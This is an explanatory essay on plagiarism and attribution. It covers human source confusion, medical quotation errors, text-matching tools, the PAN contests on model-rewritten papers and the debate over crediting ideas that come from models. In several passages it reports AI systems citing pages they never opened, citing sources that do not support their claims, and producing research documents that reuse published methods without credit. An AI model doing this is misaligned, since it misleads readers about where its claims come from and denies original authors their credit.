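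A model that recites a memorized sentence as if it were new makes a similar error, because it can produce the wording but not the source. Aerni and colleagues found that telling chat models not to copy also helps only partly. But the people in these experiments usually got the source right, so they must have stored some information about it, whereas ordinary pretraining does little to teach a model to connect a fact with the page it came from. The experiments on people tested single words and short ideas, so they don't show how often people unknowingly reproduce whole sentences.

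### Improving an idea and then claiming it

Scholars usually work on other people's ideas before repeating them, and this makes source errors more likely. In an experiment by Perfect and Stark (2012), described in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, groups of four students thought of new uses for objects such as a brick or a shoe. Each student then imagined some of the group's ideas, wrote down three improvements to each idea in another set, and did nothing further with the rest. A week later, the students listed the ideas they believed were their own, with instructions not to guess.

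The table gives averages per student. For each row, a student could have recalled up to four of their own ideas and claimed up to twelve from the rest of the group. The last column leaves out ideas that nobody suggested in the first session.

| What the student did with the ideas | Own ideas recalled | Others' ideas claimed | Others' share of the ideas listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 1.41 | 0.26 | 16% |
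| Imagined them | 2.81 | 0.50 | 15% |
| Improved them for the student's own use | 2.37 | 1.37 | 37% |
| Improved them for an older adult's use | 2.37 | 1.35 | 36% |

Imagining ideas and improving them both helped students remember their own ideas, but only improving led them to claim a larger share of other people's. It made no difference whom the improvements were for, so Perfect and Stark reject the explanation that people adopt ideas because they find them personally relevant. They think that improving an idea takes the same kind of thinking as inventing one, and that people later confuse the two. In earlier experiments, improving ideas twice led to up to 13 times as many plagiarized ideas. The effect remained when the researchers asked people directly who had suggested each idea.

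Hirsch and colleagues found that Nvidia's AI-Q, a research system, often failed to fully cite information when it assembled a report. But the system still has the notes that the model worked from, so software can compare the report with them and restore the missing citations. People who forget where an idea came from often have no such record.

### How often scholars misrepresent their sources

Medical researchers call it a *quotation error* when a paper misrepresents a source it cites, whether or not it quotes the exact words. A language model makes the same kind of error when it cites a source that doesn't support its sentence. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies covering 32,074 quotations and estimated that 16.9% contained an error.

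| Type of error | Estimated rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 8.0% | A claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, with sources that never mention the syndrome |
| Minor | 7.8% | "42 patients", where the source describes 42 abscesses in 40 patients |
| Secondary | 5.3% | A review article, cited for a result that it took from another paper |

These rates come from different sets of studies, so they don't add up to the total. The total varied widely between studies, and Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study could find a total anywhere from 5% to 46%. They found no improvement since research on the subject began in the 1980s. In an earlier study by Baethge, 21% of wrong quotations were highly important to the paper's message, and 5% were negligible.

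The same two researchers had previously estimated a higher total error rate of 25.4%, from 28 studies (Jergas and Baethge, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, 2015). Most of the drop comes from a different way of counting. Many of the older studies reported the number of references they had checked rather than the number of quotations, and papers cite each reference 1.56 times on average. If 100 references account for 156 quotations and 25 of these are wrong, the error rate is 16%, not 25%. Recounting the original 28 studies this way gives a total of 17.0%. A separate review, *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, made a similar correction and arrived at 14.5%.

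About 92% of human-written medical citations support their claims, if only major errors count. Onweller and colleagues found rates of 39% to 77% for leading commercial models answering research questions. The true gap is probably smaller, because they scored doubtful cases harshly. Google's AI Overviews are closer to the human rate, with about one in nine claims unsupported, but they were tested on easier questions.

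The human figures also cover only the citations authors included. Baethge and Jergas note that no study measured how often a claim needed a citation but had none, so there is no human figure to compare with a model's citation recall.

With both secondary quotations and chatbot links to reposted articles, the claim may be right but the wrong person gets the credit. A review article normally cites the original study, so a reader can find it in one more step, but a repost may not mention the original at all.

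### Citing papers without reading them

Misprints can reveal when authors have copied a reference from someone else's list. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury examined the 4,300 citations to a famous physics paper. They found 196 with a misprint, but only 45 different misprints, one of which occurred 78 times. Two people would very rarely make the same mistake in a four-digit page number by chance, so nearly all the repeats must come from copying.

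Let *T* be the total number of misprints and *D* the number of different ones. Suppose that everyone who made a new misprint had read the paper, and that everyone who repeated an old one had not. The share of citing authors who read the paper would then be

*R* = *D*/*T* = 45/196 = 23%

This is too high, because someone copying a reference can also make a new misprint. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore model each new author as either consulting the original or copying the reference from an earlier paper, with the same chance of a new misprint in both cases. With *N* citations in total, this gives

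*R* = (*D*/*T*) × (*N* − *T*)/(*N* − *D*) = 22%

Also correcting for the limited time misprints have had to spread lowers the result to 17%. Simkin and Roychowdhury's final estimate is about 20%.

The estimate is a less direct measure of reading than the paper's title suggests. Simkin and Roychowdhury count as a "reader" anyone who took the reference from the original paper or a reliable database, including people who never read past the first page. But an author may also read a paper carefully and still copy the reference from another list. They argue this is rare because copying a reference used to take as much effort as typing it from the original.

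*Theory of citing* (2011) discusses two earlier studies that also traced copied mistakes. One found that 23% of references were copied, and the other found that six out of seven were. The paper suggests that the lower figure may have missed references copied from a third paper.

AI research agents also cite documents they haven't opened. In Singha Roy and colleagues' study, GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the documents it cited, which is close to Simkin and Roychowdhury's estimate for physicists. But the model had at least received an excerpt from each page, and researchers can check its logs to see exactly what it opened instead of inferring it from misprints. Invented references are worse than misprinted ones, because a paper with the wrong page number is harder to find but still exists.

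### Disagreement about what counts as plagiarism

People disagree about whether a writer plagiarized even when they all know what was copied. *Do biomedical researchers differ in their perceptions of plagiarism across Europe?* reports a survey of researchers at leading universities. The last column of the table gives the chance that two randomly chosen respondents would agree about a practice, which is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the share of respondents who call it plagiarism.

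| Practice | Respondents who call it plagiarism | Chance that two agree |
|---|---|---|
| Copying text without credit | 98.6% | 97% |
| Rephrasing someone's work without credit | 83.4% | 72% |
| Using someone's ideas without credit | 67.4% | 56% |
| Copying text with credit but no quotation marks | 51.4% | 50% |

These researchers were about evenly split over missing quotation marks. Another survey, *Perceptions of plagiarism by biomedical researchers*, found similar views in Europe and China. About two-thirds of respondents objected to using ideas without credit, and about half objected to copying text without quotation marks even when the source was credited.

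People agree more easily about whether a source supports a claim than about what counts as plagiarism. In seven of the studies that Baethge and Jergas combined, raters checked quotations independently, and their agreement averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The surveys probably understate disagreement about plagiarism because they described each practice in a sentence, while someone judging two real passages also has to decide how close a paraphrase may come to the original.

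Suppose a chatbot links to a historian's page and repeats a sentence from it without quotation marks. If a developer asked people whether such answers were plagiarized, the labels would depend largely on who gave them, and a model trained on them would learn little. The developer could instead ask whether the sentence is copied and whether it has quotation marks, which software can check. When human judges disagree, it is mostly about what counts as plagiarism, whereas a model that recites from its weights may not detect that it is copying.

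### How text-matching software works

Universities and publishers look for copied passages with *text-matching software*, which companies often sell as plagiarism detection. It works in three steps:

1. **Source retrieval.** The software looks for documents that the text may have come from. It can compare fingerprints, like those that Winnowing takes from code, with an index of documents, or send phrases from the text to a web search engine.
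2. **Alignment.** The software compares the text with each of these documents in detail. It marks the matching words and joins nearby matches into passages.
3. **Report.** The software highlights the passages and lists their sources. It also gives a *similarity score*, which is usually the share of the text that lies in matching passages.

Alignment can't make up for poor retrieval, because the software compares the text only with documents it has found. Turnitin searches its own index of the web, published articles and every assignment its customers have submitted, while PlagScan searches the web through Microsoft's Bing, along with academic articles and its own pool of documents.

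Research on detection has often skipped the retrieval step. *An Evaluation Framework for Plagiarism Detection* (Potthast, Stein and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 104 papers that tested detection in prose or other text, and found that 80% of the experiments compared documents within a local collection and only 15% searched the web. A developer that matches a model's output against its full training text has an easier task than one searching the web, because the collection contains every possible training source.

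### Plagdet

Potthast and colleagues also introduced *plagdet*, a score for comparing detectors on texts in which the researchers know every copied passage. It combines character-level precision and recall with *granularity*, the average number of separate detections per copied passage found. The ideal granularity is 1.

F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and

plagdet = F1 / log₂(1 + granularity)

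Suppose an essay contains one copied passage of 1,000 characters. A detector flags three separate pieces with 900 characters in total, of which 800 lie inside the passage. Its precision is 800/900, or 0.89, and its recall is 0.80, so F1 is 0.84. The granularity is 3, and log₂(1 + 3) is 2, so plagdet is 0.42. If the detector had flagged the same characters as one piece, the divisor would have been log₂(2), or 1, and plagdet would have been 0.84. (The full measure also counts characters in the source, and a detection counts only if it points to the right source passage.)

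The penalty can change how detectors rank. *Hamtajoo* (2021), which describes a Persian plagiarism checker, lists the results of a 2016 competition. One entrant had an F1 of 0.851 but a granularity of 3.54, which reduced its plagdet to 0.39. Another had an F1 of 0.727 but found each passage in one piece, so its plagdet was also 0.727.

Potthast and colleagues penalize software for reporting a copied passage in fragments because a reader has to put them back together. They soften the penalty with a logarithm. The organizers of the PAN competition still used this measure in 2025, according to *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (2025).

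The test texts are mostly artificial. For the 2010 collection, software produced 64,558 cases of plagiarism, some by shuffling words or replacing them with related ones. Paid workers produced 4,000 more by rewriting passages as if they were cheating on homework. Potthast and colleagues avoided real cases partly because the plagiarism people have caught tends to be easy to catch. For the same reason, nobody knows how much real plagiarism detection software misses.

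Corpus matching would often score poorly on plagdet, because each changed word in a copied sentence splits the match. But researchers can't compute the score for ordinary chatbot answers, since they have no complete record of what the model copied and from where.

### A test of 15 tools

The most thorough test of commercial text-matching tools found that they often missed even exact copies. In *Testing of Support Tools for Plagiarism Detection*, Foltýnek, Dlabolová and colleagues (2020) contacted 63 vendors and tested 15 web-based tools. They made test documents in eight languages from Wikipedia, open-access papers, student theses and online articles. They copied some of the text exactly, replaced words with synonyms in other parts, and paraphrased the rest by hand. They also translated a Wikipedia article from English.

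The researchers scored each report from 0 to 5 for how much of the reused text the tool had found. A 5 meant all or almost all of it, a 2 meant half or less, and a 0 meant one sentence or less. The first two columns of figures are averages over all 15 tools.

| How the text was reused | All sources | Wikipedia only | Urkund, all sources | Turnitin, all sources | Akademia, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
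| Exact copy | 2.4 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Synonyms | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Paraphrase | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Translation | 0.3 | – | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

On average, the tools scored much higher on exact copies from Wikipedia than on exact copies from all sources together. Matching identical words is no harder in a thesis than in an encyclopedia, so the tools evidently lacked many of the other sources. Only one tool found a Czech thesis that was publicly available on a university website, and none found a Slovak paper in an open-access journal. Most tools did better on documents that combined five sources, probably because they had more chances to find at least one.

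Most tools scored low on translated texts, matching only the reference lists and words that are the same in Czech and Slovak. Missing sources can't explain this, since the original was an English Wikipedia article. Akademia did better because it compares meanings as well as words, but its database for the languages in the test was much smaller.

None of the 15 tools that Foltýnek and colleagues tested reached an overall score of 3.75, their threshold for calling a tool useful. They rated five as partially useful, including Urkund and Turnitin. Four tools produced enough false alarms to spoil their reports. Testing ended in 2019, and many of the companies have since said that they fixed various problems.

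OLMoTrace has the same trouble with paraphrases and translations but should do better on exact copies, since it searches the model's full training text. In the 2020 test, copies of a Wikipedia article on other sites could cause the tools to split one long match into many short ones, and Foltýnek and colleagues recommend listing Wikipedia first as the likelier source. AI search tools make a related mistake when they cite a syndicated copy of a news article, but they may show the reader only the copy, while a text-matching report can list both the copy and the original.

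### Why a similarity score is not a finding of plagiarism

A similarity score measures matching text, whereas plagiarism depends on credit. Here are three invented essays of 1,000 words each.

| Essay | Similarity score | Plagiarism? |
|---|---|---|
| 250 words of credited quotations and 50 words of references match other documents | 30% | No |
| 80 words match the historian's page, with no credit | 8% | Yes |
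| The whole essay is an uncredited translation of a French article, and only 20 words of references match | 2% | Yes |

The honest essay gets the highest score and the worst case of plagiarism gets the lowest. Some tools let the user exclude quotations and references, which would lower the first essay's score but would also reduce the third's to zero.

Foltýnek and colleagues say that nobody should decide a plagiarism case from a percentage, and they want vendors to stop reporting a single number. They suggest reporting the number of matching passages, the length of the longest one and the number of apparent synonym substitutions. They also want the suspicious text shown next to its possible source, so that an experienced person can judge it. Only one of the 15 tools showed the two side by side in a downloadable report.

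Eaton (2026), in *Postplagiarism and the Remaking of Education, 2000 to 2050*, also objects to calling the software plagiarism detection, and argues that universities should give up on detection. Her main reason is that people and AI now write together, so nobody can cleanly separate their contributions. This is a good argument against trying to prove who wrote an essay, but a weaker one against text matching, because a paragraph that repeats the historian's page does so whether a student or a chatbot produced it. Eaton still thinks attribution matters, as a form of respect for the people we learn from.

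Like similarity scores, the overlap rates that researchers report for language models don't show whether copying is appropriate. If a user asks for a famous speech, an answer that consists entirely of the speech has a rate of 100% and is what the user wants. Overlap is harder to judge in a chatbot's answer than in a student's essay, which is generally expected to be original, because how original the answer should be depends on the request. A reader would learn more from quotation marks and a source than from a percentage.

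## Detecting paraphrase and uncredited ideas

A thorough rewrite leaves few matching strings for software to find. Programs can still trace many rewritten scientific papers because the technical terms remain, but no program has yet proved reliable at finding borrowed ideas. Experts in a field do better. Scholars disagree about whether an idea that comes from a language model needs credit.

### Matching rewritten paragraphs

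PAN, the workshop series that ran the watermarking competition, held its plagiarism competition in 2025 for the first time since 2015, now using text rewritten by language models. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* describes a dataset of 78,038 pairs of scientific papers on similar subjects. In most pairs, the organizers had replaced paragraphs in one paper with a model's rewrites of paragraphs from the other. Competing programs received both papers, so they had to match each rewritten paragraph with its original but didn't have to search for the source paper.

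The models worked from three kinds of instructions. The simplest was to paraphrase for a professional audience. Another was to use new sentence structures and as little shared wording as possible, and the most complex was to rephrase the text completely while also following on from the previous paragraph. Almost every program found more of the plagiarism that came from the simple instruction, and all had their lowest recall on the complex one.

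A program from 2012 that looks for shared strings of words found only 8% of the plagiarized text. Most of the other programs compared *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The most successful of these, Linq, which the organizers ran themselves, found 82% of the plagiarized text with a precision of 58%. Its plagdet, a score that combines these two measures and penalizes fragmented detections, was 0.61, and the best competitor's was 0.49. In the 2014 competition, most entrants had scored above 0.8.

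The organizers can't tell whether that drop came from harder texts or from programs that were too simple, so it doesn't prove that plagiarism by models is harder to detect. On PAN's texts from 2012, Linq's plagdet was 0.17, below the old string-matching program's 0.29, partly because Linq compared whole paragraphs and the plagiarism in those texts often came in smaller pieces. A program's high score on one kind of plagiarism is evidently a poor guide to its score on another.

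False alarms were a serious problem too. The organizers had models rewrite some paragraphs without borrowing from the other paper, as many honest authors now do to polish their prose. Programs based on Llama and Qwen2 flagged these paragraphs at a higher rate than the plagiarized ones, twice as high for Llama. About three-quarters of the text that the Llama program flagged was not plagiarized. The two papers in each pair cover similar topics, so their paragraphs have similar meanings even without copying.

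The organizers also concede that the setup was artificial. Real plagiarists seldom start from someone's finished paper and swap in paragraphs from another.

### Finding the sources of a merged paper

For 2026, the organizers had models write whole papers and left the competitors to find the sources. Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, imagine someone who wants a plausible scientific paper with little effort and no visible trace of copying. Their main procedure has four steps:

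1. **Choose.** Software picks two to four related papers and avoids near-duplicates.
2. **Merge the abstracts.** A model combines the first two abstracts into one and cuts the result to about a third of its length.
3. **Write.** The model receives the short abstract and both papers, and writes a complete new paper. The instructions tell it to paraphrase and not to copy large chunks.
4. **Repeat.** If there is a third or fourth source, the model merges it with the new paper in the same way.

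Merging only the abstracts first helps the model find a single line of argument. Without that step, its output tended to read like a survey of several papers.

Four models (GPT-OSS 120B, Qwen 3.5 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1) each supplied 50 of the 200 test papers. The competitors' programs searched a corpus of 100,000 articles and returned a ranked list for each paper. Recall at 10 is the share of true sources that appear among the first ten results. The mean reciprocal rank here depends only on the highest-ranked true source.

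| Program | What it compares | Recall at 10 | Recall at 100 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JLP, the winner | Keywords and embeddings, sentence by sentence | 0.854 | 0.963 | 0.976 |
| FosuAI | Keywords, paragraph by paragraph | 0.630 | – | 0.935 |
| BM25 baseline | Keywords, whole paper | 0.577 | 0.782 | 0.832 |
| Linq baseline | Embeddings, whole paper | 0.445 | 0.726 | 0.699 |
| Number-matching baseline | Numbers, whole paper | 0.170 | 0.220 | 0.321 |

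BM25 easily beat Linq, the previous year's strongest program. A single embedding for a whole paper probably blurs its subjects together, whereas BM25 gives weight to a rare word wherever it occurs.

Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute the strength of keyword search to scientific vocabulary. Two-thirds of the test papers drew on physics and almost a third on computer science. A model can easily replace "shows" with "demonstrates", but the names of particles, algorithms and datasets have no synonyms, and a long paper contains many of them. Similarly, if a model paraphrased the invented local historian's page as "a flood in 1911 put an end to the Harrow Lane ferry", a search for "Harrow Lane" would find the source. An essay on grief or justice has fewer such terms, so recall would probably be lower outside the sciences.

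Models also tend to keep numbers unchanged when they paraphrase, so the organizers tried matching numbers. They found only 17% of the sources this way, presumably because unrelated papers contain many of the same numbers.

### One source is easier to find than all of them

BM25 usually ranked one true source at or near the top, but its first ten results missed more than 40% of the sources. The order of merging explains much of this. The model rewrites material from the first two papers again each time it adds another, so the last paper is the easiest to detect. When a merged paper had three sources, most teams' programs often found only the last one.

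JLP's program did better by searching for each sentence separately. This keeps the rest of the paper from obscuring a sentence based on a minor source. The team built 200 practice papers to tune the program and found that single sentences worked better than any longer passage.

When a paper draws on three sources, an editor who finds a plausible origin for most of it may stop looking and leave the other two uncredited.

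A person also has to check the results. The merged papers had about three sources each, so even JLP's first ten results typically included about seven papers that weren't sources. And since the organizers built every test paper from other papers, the scores don't show how a program would treat an honest paper, for which it would also return ten related articles.

### How the selection favored traceable papers

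Greiner-Petter and colleagues selected the 200 test papers from 1,000 attempts, 898 of which produced a usable paper. They filtered these by length, then had Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the rest. Papers earned points for containing many searchable clues, showing traces of at least two sources, and spreading the clues over several sections, but lost points for being too easy to trace. GPT-5.4 used the scores to choose the final 50 for each model. JLP's recall of 0.854 therefore applies to papers that the organizers kept partly because someone could find the sources, not to a random sample of what the models wrote.

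A second collection of 543 papers, which GPT-OSS wrote from three sources each in one step and with no such selection, gives some idea of the effect. FosuAI's recall at 10 rose from 0.630 to 0.775, but its mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.935 to 0.774, and BM25's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.832 to 0.570. The organizers couldn't run JLP's program on this collection because JLP had not submitted its code. More of the papers in this collection got low scores from every program, and the collection seems to mix papers that stayed close to their sources with others that hardly used them.

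Some of those failures may be due to the test papers rather than the programs. A model that receives three papers can ignore one and make things up, and Greiner-Petter and colleagues doubt that every paper in the second collection contains enough of its sources to count as plagiarism. Even the selected 200 included one paper about digital health tools and mental well-being whose supposed sources were about turning stories into video and a type of image-processing network. No program found either source, and the paper probably used neither.

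### Ideas that leave the vocabulary behind

The merged papers stayed in the same fields as their sources and kept much of the terminology, but a model can also use an idea in a different subject. Suppose the historian also argues that floods permanently closed a ferry only where a bridge stood nearby, because villages without a bridge paid for a new landing stage. A model might apply the argument to mountain railways, with landslides in place of floods and roads in place of bridges. It would be using the historian's idea, but a search for the model's words would find books about railways.

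In *All That Glitters Is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to read 50 AI-written research documents and look specifically for existing work that the documents resembled. In the clearest cases, a document's method matched a published paper's method step by step. Other documents borrowed a significant part of a published method. The researchers then asked the source papers' authors whether they agreed with the experts.

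The experts judged 24% of the documents plagiarized, and the source authors confirmed these cases. The share rises to 36% if unconfirmed cases are included. The documents did not credit the papers they resembled, and they had passed the checks built into the systems that wrote them. Other automated detectors that Gupta and Pruthi tried were also inadequate.

Briefly's *What counts as plagiarism?* reports that in January 2025, two researchers from India emailed the AI researcher Byeongjun Park to say that a manuscript used methods from one of his papers without credit. The AI Scientist, a tool from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, had come up with the idea, run the code and written the manuscript. Sakana AI clearly labels the tool's papers as AI-generated, but readers could not learn from that label that the manuscript used Park's methods.

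The 24% is a rough estimate, based on 12 of 50 documents, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 37%. It also depends on the instructions, because experts told to look for plagiarism will find resemblances that an ordinary reviewer, asked to rate a paper's novelty, would miss. They would presumably find some in human research proposals too, and a comparison under the same instructions would show how much of the 24% is peculiar to AI.

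Confirmation by the source authors removes some mistakes but may introduce others. In *Aspirational Attribution*, the law professor Brian Frye writes that "scholars are inclined to see their ideas everywhere they look". But 13 people can't have read everything, so they could also have missed sources.

The systems that wrote the documents date from 2024. The share could be lower now, because newer models have produced results that specialists accept as new, but newer models are also better at paraphrase. Nobody appears to have published a replication with 2026 models. Replacing the experts with a model would be risky, because models also report false overlaps. In Zyskind's test, when recent models flagged an earlier paper as having nearly answered a new research question, they were usually wrong, so an editor who relied on such a check would accuse many innocent people.

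### A new result with missing credit

In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) suggests that a model presenting a scientific result may have either reasoned its way to something new or returned someone's work without credit. Mossel argues that outsiders can't tell which as long as developers keep the training text closed. Even with access, they might not be able to tell, since the text could contain the result in different terms or another language.

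Mossel also describes how a user can make a false claim of novelty even when the model doesn't. The model reports only that it searched and found nothing similar, but the user takes this as evidence that the result is new and publishes it as a discovery. To make such claims testable, Mossel wants public access to the searchable training text, the training code, the model and the full transcript of prompts and answers.

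A recent proof shows that a result can be new and still leave the work behind it uncredited. In October 2026, OpenAI presented a language model's proof that a quantum version of Yang–Mills theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object. Yang–Mills theory is the mathematical basis of the modern account of nuclear forces. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians agreed to check the proof's correctness and attribution.

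The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The computer could check whether the proof was valid, but not whether it proved what OpenAI had announced. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were still comparing the proof's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. OpenAI's formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

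In their statement of November 25, Douglas and colleagues write that the earlier work the construction relies on "is not properly credited". They don't identify that work or explain why it wasn't properly credited. The model may have learned the work in training, found it in a search or arrived at the same steps independently. In any of those cases, the people who prepared the submission could have added the citations.

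The committee could find fault with the credit without knowing which of these had happened, because it judged what the construction depends on mathematically. An expert who knows the literature can see that by reading the proof. Mossel's demand for the training text is reasonable for finding out whether a model reasoned or remembered, but the text isn't necessary for deciding whom a paper should cite. That decision still requires expertise, and few papers are reviewed by a committee of five specialists.

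The committee had kept the material private while it worked, which caused considerable controversy. Douglas and colleagues think the missing credit is one reason for a short, fixed delay, so that a proof can be released with an account of what it does and does not establish. They think the physics community should decide on this policy, and until it does, they will not delay releases. They have since published the rest of OpenAI's material, marked as unassessed.

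### Whether a model's ideas need credit

In *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI*, Lemley and Ouellette separate three harms that people tend to lump together: copyright infringement, plagiarism and poor scholarship, such as failing to read the relevant literature. They want rules for each. A rule that only requires authors to disclose their use of AI doesn't distinguish someone who corrected typos from someone who handed in a paper whose thesis and text came largely from a model. Lemley and Ouellette want scholars to find and credit the sources of the ideas in AI-generated text.

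Frye replies in *Aspirational Attribution* that nobody has shown compulsory credit does any good. Scholars already have to publish to get jobs, tenure and funding, and most of their work is never cited, so Frye doubts the defenders' view that credit encourages people to write. Frye compares plagiarism rules to fences around common land and thinks they mostly benefit established scholars. Someone who uses a model could look up every phrase in its answer, but so could any reader. Because models tend to reproduce conventional wisdom, Frye would presume that an idea from a model belongs to no one. Authors could still give credit where they think it is helpful or deserved.

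The presumption is probably right for most of what models write, since widely repeated text affects them most. But it fails when someone has a real claim to credit. A method that matches a single published paper step by step, for example, isn't conventional wisdom. Frye's point about searching is also weaker than it looks, because if the author does the search, hundreds of readers don't have to, and only the author knows which passages came from a model.

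Frye asks for evidence that credit has good effects. One plausible effect is that it helps readers find later criticism and corrections of an idea. Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Provenance Problem*, imagine that a model gives a scholar an argument from an obscure paper that Smith published in 1975. In 1978, García found an error in it, and in 1981 Müller repaired the argument. A reader who sees Smith's name can find both replies. Without it, scholars may repeat the error or spend time rediscovering the repair. This example isn't the measurement Frye wants, but it would justify a rule requiring credit even for someone who doesn't care about Smith's reputation.

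Earp and colleagues also explain why disclosing AI use isn't enough. Plagiarism involves two wrongs: one person gets credit without earning it, and another loses credit she deserves. A scholar who publishes every prompt and draft avoids the first wrong, but Smith still doesn't get credit.

How badly this wrongs Smith depends on whether her paper influenced the answer, which is uncertain for an obscure paper. Earp and colleagues contrast her paper with the Bible, which a model may well quote word for word, and with a paper that is well known in a small field and probably had some effect on the answer. A model could arrive at Smith's idea by chance, even if she had never written about it, and they think the wrong is less direct in that case. But priority is easier to establish than influence, and a scholar who finds Smith's paper before publishing should cite it, however the model arrived at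 the idea.

### Who is responsible for looking

David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini hold the user responsible. Northwestern University's *Policing plagiarism of ideas in generative AI-assisted research writing* (2026) summarizes their commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They think verbatim plagiarism is becoming less of a problem because models rephrase so easily, but plagiarism of ideas remains one. They recommend that definitions of research misconduct state that a person can commit it while using generative AI. Hosseini points out that people who skip background research may not know that the tool's output is plagiarized, and he hopes the new wording would make them more careful.

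A new definition would make it clear whom to accuse, but the accusation would still be hard to prove. Under US federal policy, investigators have to show that a researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Someone who had never heard of Smith did not act knowingly, so investigators would have to show recklessness. According to *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, only a few cases have led to findings based on recklessness alone. Someone would also first have to notice the resemblance to Smith's paper.

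Martin (2026), in *Automated plagiarism*, would call the model a plagiarist too. Martin compares it to a speechwriter who copies from someone else's speech and gives the result to a politician, who then takes credit for it. Others object that plagiarism requires intent, and Martin accepts that models lack it. The disagreement is partly about what "plagiarism" means, but it affects where people look for a remedy. If only users can plagiarize, a developer has less reason to build a tool that cites its sources.

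Earp and colleagues describe a similar problem with assigning blame. If a scholar repeats an idea of Smith's that a colleague passed off as his own over lunch, the scholar and the colleague can share the blame. If the idea came from a model instead, it makes no sense to blame the model, so part of the responsibility seems to disappear. They find responsibility easier to assign when the model took the idea from a document in its input. A scholar who supplied Smith's paper and failed to check it is clearly at fault, and if a search system retrieved the paper but didn't cite it, its developer can correct that flaw.

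When a model suggests an idea from its weights, Earp and colleagues and Mossel advise authors to check the literature before claiming it as new. Mossel would also consider keeping scientific papers out of commercial models until the models credit sources reliably, or delaying the public release of new papers. A delay would protect their authors' credit but also keep the papers from human readers, which is a much greater drawback than the extra work of checking. In a technical field, an author could copy JLP's approach and search for each important sentence separately, without stopping at the first good match. That search would still fail to trace the railway version of the historian's argument to its source, and the author's best chance of finding it would be to show the draft to someone who knows the history of river crossings.
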